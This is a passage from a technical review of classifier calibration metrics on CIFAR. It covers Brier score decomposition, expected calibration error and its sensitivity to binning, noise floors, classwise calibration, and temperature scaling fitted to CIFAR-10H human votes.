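| Calibration error, average of | Σ C_k ln(C_k / p_k) | Σ (p_k − C_k)² |
| Refinement, average of | −Σ C_k ln C_k | Σ C_k(1 − C_k) |
| Uncertainty on CIFAR-10 | 2.303 | 0.90 |
| Uncertainty on CIFAR-100 | 4.605 | 0.99 |

The uncertainty is the Brier score of the best constant prediction. That prediction is uniform over the classes, because each test set has equal numbers of images from every class.

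*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods on CIFAR, incorrectly defines resolution and reliability by the same expression, the average squared distance between the predictions and the overall class frequencies. The two terms would cancel, and every classifier would score 0.90 on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method scores 0.175 there, so the error is in the formulas for the components and not in the total score. Reliability requires the class frequencies among images with the same prediction, which are hard to estimate when nearly every image has its own probability vector.

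Bröcker also examined when one forecaster is better informed than another. If forecaster 1 could imitate forecaster 2's forecasts by randomizing its own, then forecaster 1's refinement is at least as good under every strictly proper score. The total score can still favour forecaster 2 if forecaster 1 is miscalibrated. For example, model B's confidences contain more information than model A's single confidence, so B has better refinement. B's calibration error outweighs this advantage in the Brier score but not in NLL.

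### Calibration error as removable loss

Berta and colleagues proved that the calibration error of a proper score equals the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. In symbols, for a classifier f and a recalibration function g that turns one probability vector into another,

calibration error of f = loss(f) − min over g of loss(g applied to f).

The proof uses the decomposition. Images with the same prediction p all receive the prediction g(p) after recalibration, and their labels still follow C. Their expected loss is s(C, C) plus the penalty for reporting g(p) instead of C. Only the penalty depends on g, and it is zero when g(p) = C. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) uses the same argument to show that recalibration can remove only the calibration error.

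This identity lets researchers estimate calibration error without grouping predictions. They can fit a recalibration function on some images and measure how much it lowers the loss on others. The drop estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement. The method also works for 100 classes, where grouping whole probability vectors is impractical.

A fitted recalibration function is never better than the ideal one, so on average the drop in Brier score understates the calibration error. For model B, temperature scaling removes only 0.076 of the 0.162 calibration error. A more flexible function gives a tighter estimate, but it can overfit when fitted on few images. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) builds an estimator on the identity.

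### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

The training loss contains both calibration error and refinement, but only the calibration error is easy to remove after training. No function applied to the finished predictions can lower the refinement. Berta and colleagues therefore propose choosing the training epoch by refinement alone and calibrating afterwards. They estimate refinement by the validation NLL after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling leaves the refinement of the full probability vector unchanged, because multiplying the scaled logits by T undoes it.

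The proposal matters only if calibration error and refinement reach their minimum at different times during training. This can happen, for example, when a linear classifier separates two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The refinement then depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while the calibration error also depends on its length. For any direction better than chance, one length brings the calibration error to zero, and temperature scaling can rescale the weights to that length. Training can therefore keep improving the direction after the weights have become too long for good calibration.

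For logistic regression with many features, Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error were generally lowest at different regularization strengths (how strongly training penalizes large weights). When most features were about equally informative, calibration error reached its minimum first, as it does in image networks. When a few informative features lay among many weak ones, refinement error usually reached its minimum first. Choosing the regularization strength by refinement error lowered the final loss by 2% in one typical example and by up to 25% in the most favourable settings.

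They also tested the method on images, training a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet ten times on each dataset for 300 epochs, with 10% of the training images held out. They selected an epoch by one of several validation metrics and always applied temperature scaling to the selected network. The table gives the average summed Brier score on the test images.

| Network and dataset | Epoch chosen by NLL | Epoch chosen by Brier score | Epoch chosen by NLL after temperature scaling |
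|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.366 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

On CIFAR-10 the Brier score improvement of 0.005 to 0.006 exceeds the confidence intervals, which are at most ±0.003. On CIFAR-100 the Brier scores hardly differ, although the Wide ResNet's NLL fell from 0.798 to 0.771. Its accuracy barely changed, so the drop in NLL probably comes from images whose true class had a very low probability, which affect NLL far more than the Brier score. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the method made almost no difference to either score.

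Choosing the epoch by the raw Brier score worked just as well on CIFAR-10 and avoids fitting a temperature after every epoch. On CIFAR-100 it did not lower the NLL. The Wide ResNet had an NLL of 0.803, slightly worse than with the ordinary choice of epoch. The estimate of refinement can also overfit when the validation set is small, which makes the method less dependable.

### Brier score and calibration

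Under the decomposition, better refinement alone can lower the Brier score, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better calibration, although papers often treat it as a sign of this. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* says that low scores mean the model is well calibrated. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) interprets 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, but adds that the score also reflects accuracy.

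A model can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated. A uniform guess on CIFAR-10 is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.90 is far worse than that of any ordinary network. Suppose a third model, C, gives the same right and wrong answers as A and B on the ten images, with confidence 0.95 when it is right and 0.50 when it is wrong. Its summed Brier score is 0.236, well below A's 0.356. However, A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, while C is underconfident in its right answers and very overconfident in its wrong ones.

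A trained network's Brier score can improve without better calibration. In the ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10, choosing the epoch by Brier score instead of NLL lowered the test Brier score from 0.080 to 0.073, while the expected calibration error went from 0.006 to 0.007. The improvement came from better classification, with accuracy rising from 94.6% to 95.1%.

Forecasts with equal Brier scores can also differ in calibration. Hoessly simulated 1,000 yes-or-no events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. Forecasts that were always 0.1 too high and forecasts that were randomly 0.1 too high or too low both had a median score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for the true probabilities. The forecasts that were always too high are miscalibrated. The forecasts with random errors are almost calibrated, because the errors average out among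 events with the same forecast, except near 0 and 1, but they have lost refinement.

Comparisons of Brier scores across datasets are even less informative about calibration. In another of Hoessly's simulations, a model that overestimated every osteoporosis risk by 0.1 had a median score of 0.064, whereas perfect forecasts in a simulation of smoking scored 0.168 because smoking was harder to predict. For the same reason, Brier scores of 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on CIFAR-100 do not show that a network is better calibrated on CIFAR-10.

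When refinement is equal, a lower Brier score indicates better calibration, apart from sampling noise and with calibration error measured as squared distance. This applies to one network before and after temperature scaling, which leaves refinement unchanged. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* recommends the Brier score only for relative assessment of calibration, but even a relative comparison requires equal refinement.

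The square root of the Brier score is also an upper bound on the root-mean-square calibration error, since refinement cannot be negative. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) derives this bound and notes that it tightens as accuracy rises. The bound is still loose on CIFAR-10, where a Brier score of 0.073 guarantees only that the root-mean-square distance between the predicted probabilities and the true frequencies is at most 0.27.

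## Expected calibration error

Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score mix calibration error with refinement. Expected calibration error (ECE) leaves refinement out and measures only how far a classifier's confidence lies from its accuracy. Guo and colleagues define it as the average gap

ECE = E[ |P(correct | confidence = p) − p| ],

where the average E runs over the confidences p that the classifier produces. Suppose a classifier gives half of its answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with confidence 0.6 and gets 65% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075.

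### The estimate from bins

Researchers estimate the gaps from groups of images with similar confidence. They split the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, so that bin m holds the images with confidence above (m − 1)/M and up to m/M. For each bin they compute the accuracy acc_m, which is the share of its n_m images that the classifier gets right, and the average confidence conf_m. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n test images:

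ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |acc_m − conf_m|.

In bin m, n_m × acc_m is the number of right answers, and n_m × conf_m is the number expected if the confidences were accurate. An ECE of 0.046 on 10,000 images therefore means that the absolute differences between these two counts add up to 460 across the bins. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, and it equals that difference when every bin errs in the same direction. The estimate also depends on the bins, as the next section explains.

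A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

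A plain reliability diagram doesn't show how many images are in each bin. On CIFAR-10, where most confidences are close to 1, a large gap at confidence 0.5 may come from only a few dozen images. Some diagrams also place each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's average confidence, which can shift it by up to half a bin width. With 15 bins that is 0.033, about as large as the ECE of many CIFAR-10 networks.

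Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, regardless of how many predictions the bin holds. It suits applications where the worst case matters, but a nearly empty bin can determine it. After applying one correction method, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.54% and an MCE of 72.64% for the same 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. A bin with a gap that large can hold at most 74 of the 10,000 test images, because more would push the ECE above 0.54%.

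### Models A and B

With the usual 15 bins, models A and B from the ten-image example fill one bin and two bins.

| Model | Bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.733 to 0.800 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.867 to 0.933 | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.933 to 1 | 8 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

A has an ECE and MCE of 0, while B has an ECE of 0.188 and an MCE of 0.90. B has the better NLL, and their Brier scores differ by less than 1%, so ECE favours A by far the most strongly.

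Some published formulas contain a mistake that reverses this ranking and, if implemented as printed, would reward a network for being confidently wrong. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) defines conf_m as the average probability of the true class instead of the predicted class. These probabilities are the same when the prediction is right and differ when it is wrong. Under the misprinted formula, A's average "confidence" becomes 0.644, because its two mistakes count with probability 0.022 instead of 0.80, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.156. B's two mistakes count with probability 0.011, which nearly matches their accuracy of 0, so its ECE falls from 0.188 to 0.010.

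### What ECE ignores

ECE does not penalise A for giving every answer the same confidence, or reward B for giving its two mistakes the lowest confidences. Any network can reach an ECE of 0 by giving every answer a confidence equal to the network's accuracy. A network with 95% accuracy would use 0.95 for every image, and its confidences would then no longer separate easy images from hard ones.

A classifier can also have a perfect ECE without being accurate. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 and always answers "cat" has an ECE of 0. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove a general version: a classifier is calibrated if it groups images by the value of any function, however crude, and reports the true class frequencies within each group. For example, a classifier that can only tell vehicles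 from animals on CIFAR-10 would give each of the four vehicle classes 0.25 for a vehicle image and each of the six animal classes 0.167 for an animal image. This classifier is perfectly calibrated and has 20% accuracy.

ECE is therefore not a proper score. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has a population ECE of 0, but so do all these uninformative ones. On a finite, balanced test set, reporting the true probabilities even scores worse than guessing uniformly, because chance leaves small gaps between confidence and accuracy in the bins, while the uniform guess has an ECE of exactly 0.

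Ashukha and colleagues conclude that an infinite temperature minimises ECE. For ECE on the predicted class, this is true only if the probabilities are exactly uniform and ties go to one fixed class. A finite temperature doesn't change the predicted classes, so a CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy keeps that accuracy at a very high temperature, while its confidences fall close to 0.10. Its ECE is then about 0.85.

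An ECE is informative only alongside the accuracy and a proper score. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) likewise recommends reporting the error rate together with the Brier score or NLL.

### The experiments behind current practice

Guo and colleagues used the binned estimate from a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht as their main metric, with 15 equal-width bins. Most later CIFAR papers follow them. The table gives Guo and colleagues' error rates and ECEs in percent, before and after temperature scaling (TS).

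| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ECE | ECE after TS | CIFAR-100 error | ECE | ECE after TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| ResNet, 110 layers, stochastic depth | 5.64 | 4.12 | 0.60 | 24.91 | 12.67 | 0.96 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 6.96 | 4.52 | 0.54 | 28.00 | 15.00 | 2.32 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 5.91 | 3.28 | 0.33 | 26.45 | 10.37 | 1.18 |
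| LeNet, 5 layers | 15.57 | 3.02 | 0.93 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.02 |

The 110-layer ResNet classifies 72.2% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If it is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 88.7%. LeNet, a design from 1998, has a much lower ECE of 4.85% on CIFAR-100, and Guo and colleagues concluded from this contrast that modern networks are poorly calibrated. The contrast is mild on CIFAR-10, where LeNet's ECE is 3.02% and the DenseNet's is 3.28%. LeNet also makes far more mistakes. After temperature scaling, the ResNet has both lower error and lower ECE than LeNet on CIFAR-100.

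Guo and colleagues varied one factor at a time on CIFAR-100 to see which were associated with miscalibration. They increased the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer and the width of a 14-layer ResNet. In both series, ECE grew substantially while the error fell, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. They then added batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network during training, to a 6-layer convolutional network. Accuracy improved slightly and calibration got worse, whatever the learning rate. They also trained the 110-layer ResNet with different amounts of weight decay. ECE kept falling as weight decay increased well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

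Guo and colleagues also compared temperature scaling with vector scaling, which gives each class its own factor and offset. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE was 1.26% after temperature scaling and 1.32% after vector scaling, and the fitted factors were nearly equal across classes. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that one number can describe most of it. Their evidence covers only the probability of the predicted class.

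### Overconfidence since 2017

Simpler classifiers can be overconfident, as large networks can. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with few parameters and plenty of data.

Not all large networks are overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on altered versions of it. Vision Transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, and MLP-Mixer, which uses only fully connected layers, were accurate and well calibrated. Neither family uses convolutions. Larger models within a family usually had a slightly higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues had found, but also a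 lower classification error.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-based model on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect that architecture matters most, but they did not isolate its effect.

Some newer networks are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet. ConvNeXt is more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but has a higher ECE (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

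ECE takes absolute values, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and an underconfident model can appear to improve when its inputs get worse. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images more strongly, the new models' accuracy dropped faster than their confidence, which reduced their underconfidence and lowered their ECE. For EVA, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two strongest levels of corruption.

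These studies used ImageNet, and their findings may not hold on CIFAR. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and a pretrained Vision Transformer for CIFAR-10. The fitted temperatures were 2.03 and 2.04, so both networks were clearly overconfident, and the Vision Transformer had no advantage. Overconfidence is still the safer assumption for CIFAR, but a reliability diagram or the fitted temperature shows whether a given network is overconfident or underconfident.

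### Top-label, classwise and full calibration

The usual ECE checks only the probability of the predicted class. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the example of a car that classifies what is in front of it to show why this may not be enough. One classifier gives "no creature" 0.9, "person" 0.1 and "animal" 0, and another gives 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Both predict "no creature" with the same confidence, but the car should react differently to a possible person than to a possible animal. Researchers distinguish three levels of calibration, under several names.

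| Level | Other names | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Top-label | confidence calibration, argmax calibration | Of the answers with confidence c, a share c is right. |
| Classwise | marginal calibration | For every class k, of the images whose probability for k is q, a share q belongs to k. |
| Full | multiclass calibration, strong calibration | Of the images with the same probability vector, the class shares equal that vector. |

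A classifier can be top-label calibrated without being calibrated for each class. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures as cat or dog, always with confidence 0.8. It answers "cat" 50 times and is right 45 times, and it answers "dog" 50 times and is right 35 times. Overall, 80 of the 100 answers are right, so the classifier is top-label calibrated. But 90% of the pictures with a cat probability of 0.8 are cats, and only 70% of those with a dog probability of 0.8 are dogs, and these two errors cancel when the classes are pooled.

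With only two classes, classwise and full calibration are equivalent, because one probability determines the other. Top-label calibration is still weaker, as the cats and dogs example shows. Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both make the common mistake of stating that all three conditions are equivalent in this case.

Kull and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network, a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. To test whether its ECE after temperature scaling was larger than chance would explain, they drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own probabilities, which makes the network perfectly calibrated for those labels, and computed the ECE for each set. Only 170 sets had a higher ECE than the real labels, a p-value of 0.017, so they did not reject top-label calibration at their threshold of 0.01. The same test rejected classwise calibration,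 with a p-value below 0.0001.

The network's probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were off in the opposite direction. A single temperature cannot correct both. Guo and colleagues' finding that a single temperature is enough therefore holds better for the confidence than for the other probabilities.

Kull and colleagues proposed classwise ECE to measure the second level. It computes the binned gap for each class separately, using that class's probability on all test images, and averages over the K classes. The values are small by construction. If r is the average probability the network gives the true class, then classwise ECE is at most 2(1 − r)/K by the triangle inequality. For r = 0.75 on CIFAR-100, it cannot exceed 0.005, so a classwise ECE of 0.004 is not a good result.

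The limit also shows that the classwise ECE reported by Kull and colleagues must be on a different scale. They report 0.1857 for their wide ResNet after temperature scaling, but an average that large on CIFAR-10 would require r to be at most 0.07. Their own correction, Dirichlet calibration, fits a full matrix and one offset per class to the log probabilities, and it lowered the reported value by only 3%.

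Classwise ECE has the same main weakness as the usual ECE, and Ashukha and colleagues' warning about temperature does apply to it. With 15 equal-width bins on CIFAR-10, a very high temperature moves every class probability close to 0.10, so they all fall into the same bin. Because each class makes up exactly a tenth of the test set, classwise ECE then approaches 0.

A classifier can pass the first two tests and still fail the third. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed one with three classes and six equally common probability vectors. Two of these vectors give the first class a probability of 0.1. The true frequency of that class is 0.2 for one vector and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.1, and the remaining errors cancel in the same way. Silva Filho and colleagues give a rare case of a classifier that is classwise calibrated but not top-label calibrated. Of its 40 images, the 20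 with confidence 0.4 have an accuracy of 0.35.

Full calibration is hard to check on CIFAR, since almost every image has its own vector of 10 or 100 probabilities. For CIFAR-10, Vaicenavicius and colleagues merged the ten classes into three groups and drew a two-dimensional reliability diagram, which tests only the probabilities of the merged groups.

### Calibration against human votes

All these definitions compare probabilities with one label per image, but some CIFAR images are so blurry that people disagree about what they show. If 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog, a confidence of 0.99 in "cat" matches the label in the dataset but overstates how much people agree.

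CIFAR-10H makes this disagreement measurable. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each of 2,571 participants classified 200 images, 20 per class, by clicking one of ten labels. The researchers asked them to be quick and accurate but set no time limit. After every 20 trials, participants classified an obvious image as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. Each image has 51 judgments on average, and at least 47.

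The votes contain information that single labels lack. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H images, once with the votes and once with the single labels, and tested them on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Training on votes lowered the average NLL, measured against the single labels, from 0.7 to 0.5 and raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%.

Tao and colleagues measured calibration by drawing one label for each image at random from the votes, computing ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and averaging the result over 100 draws. They fitted corrections on 5,000 of the test images and evaluated them on the other 5,000. The ResNet-50 had 97.3% accuracy and the Vision Transformer 98.1%.

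| Correction | ResNet-50: T | ResNet-50: ECE against votes | Vision Transformer: T | Vision Transformer: ECE against votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.97% | 1 | 4.99% |
| Temperature fitted on majority labels | 2.03 | 4.29% | 2.04 | 4.48% |
| Temperature fitted on all votes | 3.18 | 1.51% | 3.07 | 0.85% |
| Temperature fitted on one random vote per image | 3.14 | 1.45% | 3.07 | 0.81% |

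Ordinary temperature scaling removes little of the error against the votes. More flexible corrections fitted on majority labels did no better, with errors of 4.29% to 4.46% for the ResNet-50, so the problem is the labels used for fitting. For the images that 70% of people call cats, the majority label is always "cat", so a lower temperature, which raises the confidence in "cat", always lowers the NLL. The NLL computed on the votes is instead lowest when the probability of "cat" is 0.7, which requires a higher temperature.

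In a simulation with one such ambiguous group, Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against randomly drawn labels.

Fitting the temperature to one random vote per image works as well as using all 51, because the NLL for a randomly drawn vote equals, on average, the NLL for the full distribution of votes. This reduces the number of votes needed from about 255,000 to 5,000. Tao and colleagues also tried a method that uses no votes. It softens the majority labels by an amount estimated from the network's probabilities, and it reached 1.57% for the ResNet-50 and 2.37% for the Vision Transformer.

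The votes are the better target for fitting the temperature if the confidence is meant to show how ambiguous a picture is to people, but the dataset's labels are better if it is meant to show how often the network will match those labels. The votes record how often hurried online workers choose each label, and some of the disagreement comes from careless clicks.

The effect looks much smaller in a second study. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers from scratch and fitted one temperature on single labels and another on the votes for half of the test images. The second temperature was 1.26 to 1.32 times the first, but it improved the Brier score against the votes by only 0.002 to 0.003. For the ResNet-50, that score fell from 0.139 to 0.136, while ECE against the majority labels rose only slightly, from 0.020 to 0.022.

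The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the ResNet-50's Brier score against the votes also fell by only 0.002, from 0.112 to 0.110, while its ECE fell from 4.29% to 1.51%. The fall in the Brier score is small because the score squares the gap, and 0.043 squared is about 0.002. Dogah also reports that the improvement grows with network size, but a rise from 0.002 to 0.003 over three networks is weak evidence for that.

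A third study measured both ECE on single labels and closeness to the votes. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one network on CIFAR-10, froze it, and attached different final stages, or heads, to the same features. The ordinary softmax head had an ECE of 0.0355. A head that keeps the length of the feature vector fixed, which limits how large the logits can grow, had an ECE of 0.0146. A variant of this head that replaces softmax with a rule from quantum mechanics had an ECE of 0.0819. Temperature scaling raised ECE to 0.0510, whereas Guo and colleagues found that it lowered ECE on every CIFAR network, so the temperature scaling baseline may be unusually weak here.

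Jafari and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the human votes to each head's probabilities. The wave function head had the lowest value, 0.336. Their list of variants uses that name for the quantum-mechanical rule. If the two are the same head, then the head with the highest ECE on single labels came closest to the human votes.

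## How the choice of bins changes ECE

Binned ECE can be lower or higher than the true calibration error, depending on the number of bins and the position of their edges. Wide bins hide miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. Bins with few predictions inflate ECE, because chance moves a bin's accuracy away from its average confidence and the absolute value counts every such gap as positive.

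### Cancellation inside a bin

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon et al., 2019) gives an example in which a classifier makes 1,000 predictions. It makes 450 with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all correct. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.550, so the ECE is 0.003. The real calibration error is 0.465, the weighted average of the gaps at the two confidences, 0.52 and 0.42. Fifteen equal-width bins have an edge at 0.533, which separates the two groups and raises the ECE to 0.465.

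*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, the binned ECE is never larger than the true calibration error. Let a(c) be the accuracy at confidence c. A bin contributes the absolute value of the average of a(c) − c to the binned ECE, and the average of |a(c) − c| to the true error. The first is at most the second because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values.

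With unlimited data, splitting every bin into smaller ones can raise the ECE but can't lower it. Twenty equal-width bins therefore can't give a lower ECE than ten, but 15 can, because some of the 15 bins straddle an edge between two of the ten.

Kumar, Liang and Ma also showed that for any fixed set of bins, there is data for which the binned ECE is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. The confidences in this data lie close to 0.5, and within each bin the less confident predictions are always right and the more confident ones always wrong. Real accuracy is unlikely to jump like this, but we can't rule it out from a finite test set without assuming something about how smoothly accuracy changes with confidence.

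Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend classifiers that output only a limited number of different probabilities, so that their calibration error can be measured. Their method fits a smooth correction to the probabilities on held-out images, then replaces each corrected probability with the average of its bin.

They also measured how the estimate grows with the number of bins, using a root-mean-square version of ECE. For a VGG-16 network on ImageNet, the estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They found a similar rise on CIFAR-10. For ordinary ECE on 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the confidence intervals were too wide to draw a conclusion. A rise with the number of bins is ambiguous evidence that coarser bins hide calibration error, because noise alone also produces a rise.

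### The noise floor

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and bin b holds n_b images with confidence p. The expected accuracy in the bin is p, but the observed accuracy varies around it with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). For a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations, so the expected gap is √(2p(1 − p)/(πn_b)). The weighted average over the bins is the noise floor, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier gets on average:

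noise floor ≈ Σ_b (n_b/n) √(2p_b(1 − p_b)/(πn_b)).

If all B bins hold the same number of images and have the same p, this simplifies to √(2Bp(1 − p)/(πn)). Doubling the number of bins raises the floor as much as halving the test set. The table gives the floor in percentage points for p = 0.95.

| Number of equal-mass bins | 10,000 test images | 5,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
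| 10 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.74 | 2.46 |

In the extreme case, each image has its own bin. The accuracy in each bin is then 0 or 1, and the gap is the distance between that value and the image's confidence. On the ten images, this gives model A an ECE of 0.32, even though it is perfectly calibrated, and model B an ECE of 0.188. The usual 15 equal-width bins give A an ECE of 0 and B the same 0.188, so giving each image its own bin reverses the ranking.

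Chance inflates ECE most for the best-calibrated classifiers, so subtracting the same floor from every reported ECE would not correct for it. In a calibrated bin, the measured absolute gap is on average 0.80 standard errors too large. If a bin's true gap is twice its standard error, the excess is only about 0.02 standard errors, because chance rarely reverses the sign of the gap and upward and downward fluctuations nearly cancel.

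Real CIFAR-10 confidences are skewed rather than constant at 0.95, which lowers the floor. Suppose 12 of 15 equal-mass bins have an accuracy of 0.995 and the other three have 0.77. The overall accuracy is still 0.95, but the floor falls from 0.67 to 0.43 points. For a given accuracy and number of bins, the formula gives its highest value when all bins have the same accuracy, so the values in the table are upper limits. At 79% accuracy, which is typical for CIFAR-100, the upper limit for 15 bins and 10,000 images is 1.26 points.

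Researchers can also compute the floor for a particular network by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from its predicted probabilities and averaging the resulting ECEs, as Kull and colleagues did for their wide ResNet.

Many published differences in ECE are no larger than the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network would show by chance. Guo and colleagues measured ECEs of 3.0% to 4.6% on CIFAR-10 before temperature scaling, far above that level. After temperature scaling, the ECEs were 0.33% to 0.93%, about as large as chance would produce, so we can't use them to tell which of the five scaled networks is best calibrated.

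The same holds for newer correction methods. Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, report 0.60%, 0.66% and 0.69% for their three best methods on CIFAR-10. The third has a standard deviation of 0.45 points over five random seeds. Averaging over seeds makes the figures steadier but does not remove the floor, because noise inflates the ECE of every run. According to an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also chose each method's settings by the lowest test ECE, which favours settings that happen to fit the noise in the test labels. (Their main text says that they used the calibration set.)

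### Model B after temperature scaling

The number of bins can also change whether a correction seems to help. Fitting temperature scaling on the same ten images gives model B a temperature of about 1.56. The table compares this with the original model and with a temperature of 0.9, which makes B even more confident.

| T | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | NLL | ECE, one bin | ECE, 15 equal-width bins |
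|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.994 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.172 | 0.188 |
| 1.56 | 0.895 | 0.648 | 0.737 | 0.046 | 0.214 |

With one bin, ECE is the difference between the average confidence and the accuracy of 0.80. Temperature scaling lowers the average confidence from 0.972 to 0.846, so the one-bin ECE falls to 0.046. Most of this fall comes from cancellation, because B is now underconfident on its eight right answers and still overconfident on its two mistakes.

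With 15 bins, the two groups fall into different bins. The gap for the mistakes shrinks from 0.90 to 0.65, but the gap for the correct answers grows from 0.01 to 0.105. The second group has four times as many images, so the weighted average rises from 0.188 to 0.214.

NLL improves because it penalises large errors disproportionately, so the reduction in error on wrong predictions outweighs the new error on correct ones. Temperature scaling leaves refinement unchanged, so the whole drop in NLL is a drop in calibration error measured by NLL, even though calibration error measured as an average absolute gap rises. Nixon and colleagues also observed that the temperature with the lowest calibration error was not the one with the lowest NLL.

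A worse problem appears at a temperature of 0.9, where the 15-bin ECE falls from 0.188 to 0.183 although B has become more overconfident and its NLL has risen. The ECE falls because the confidence on the mistakes moves just over the bin edge at 0.933, into the same bin as the right answers, where the gaps of the two groups partly cancel. The average gap within the two groups rises from 0.188 to 0.191. Measures without fixed bin edges avoid such jumps.

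### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins suit CIFAR poorly because most confidences are close to 1. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, fitted a smooth curve to the confidences of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. According to that curve, about 93% of the images have a confidence above 0.933, which puts them in the top one of 15 bins. The curve fitted for the same architecture on CIFAR-100 gives about 77%.

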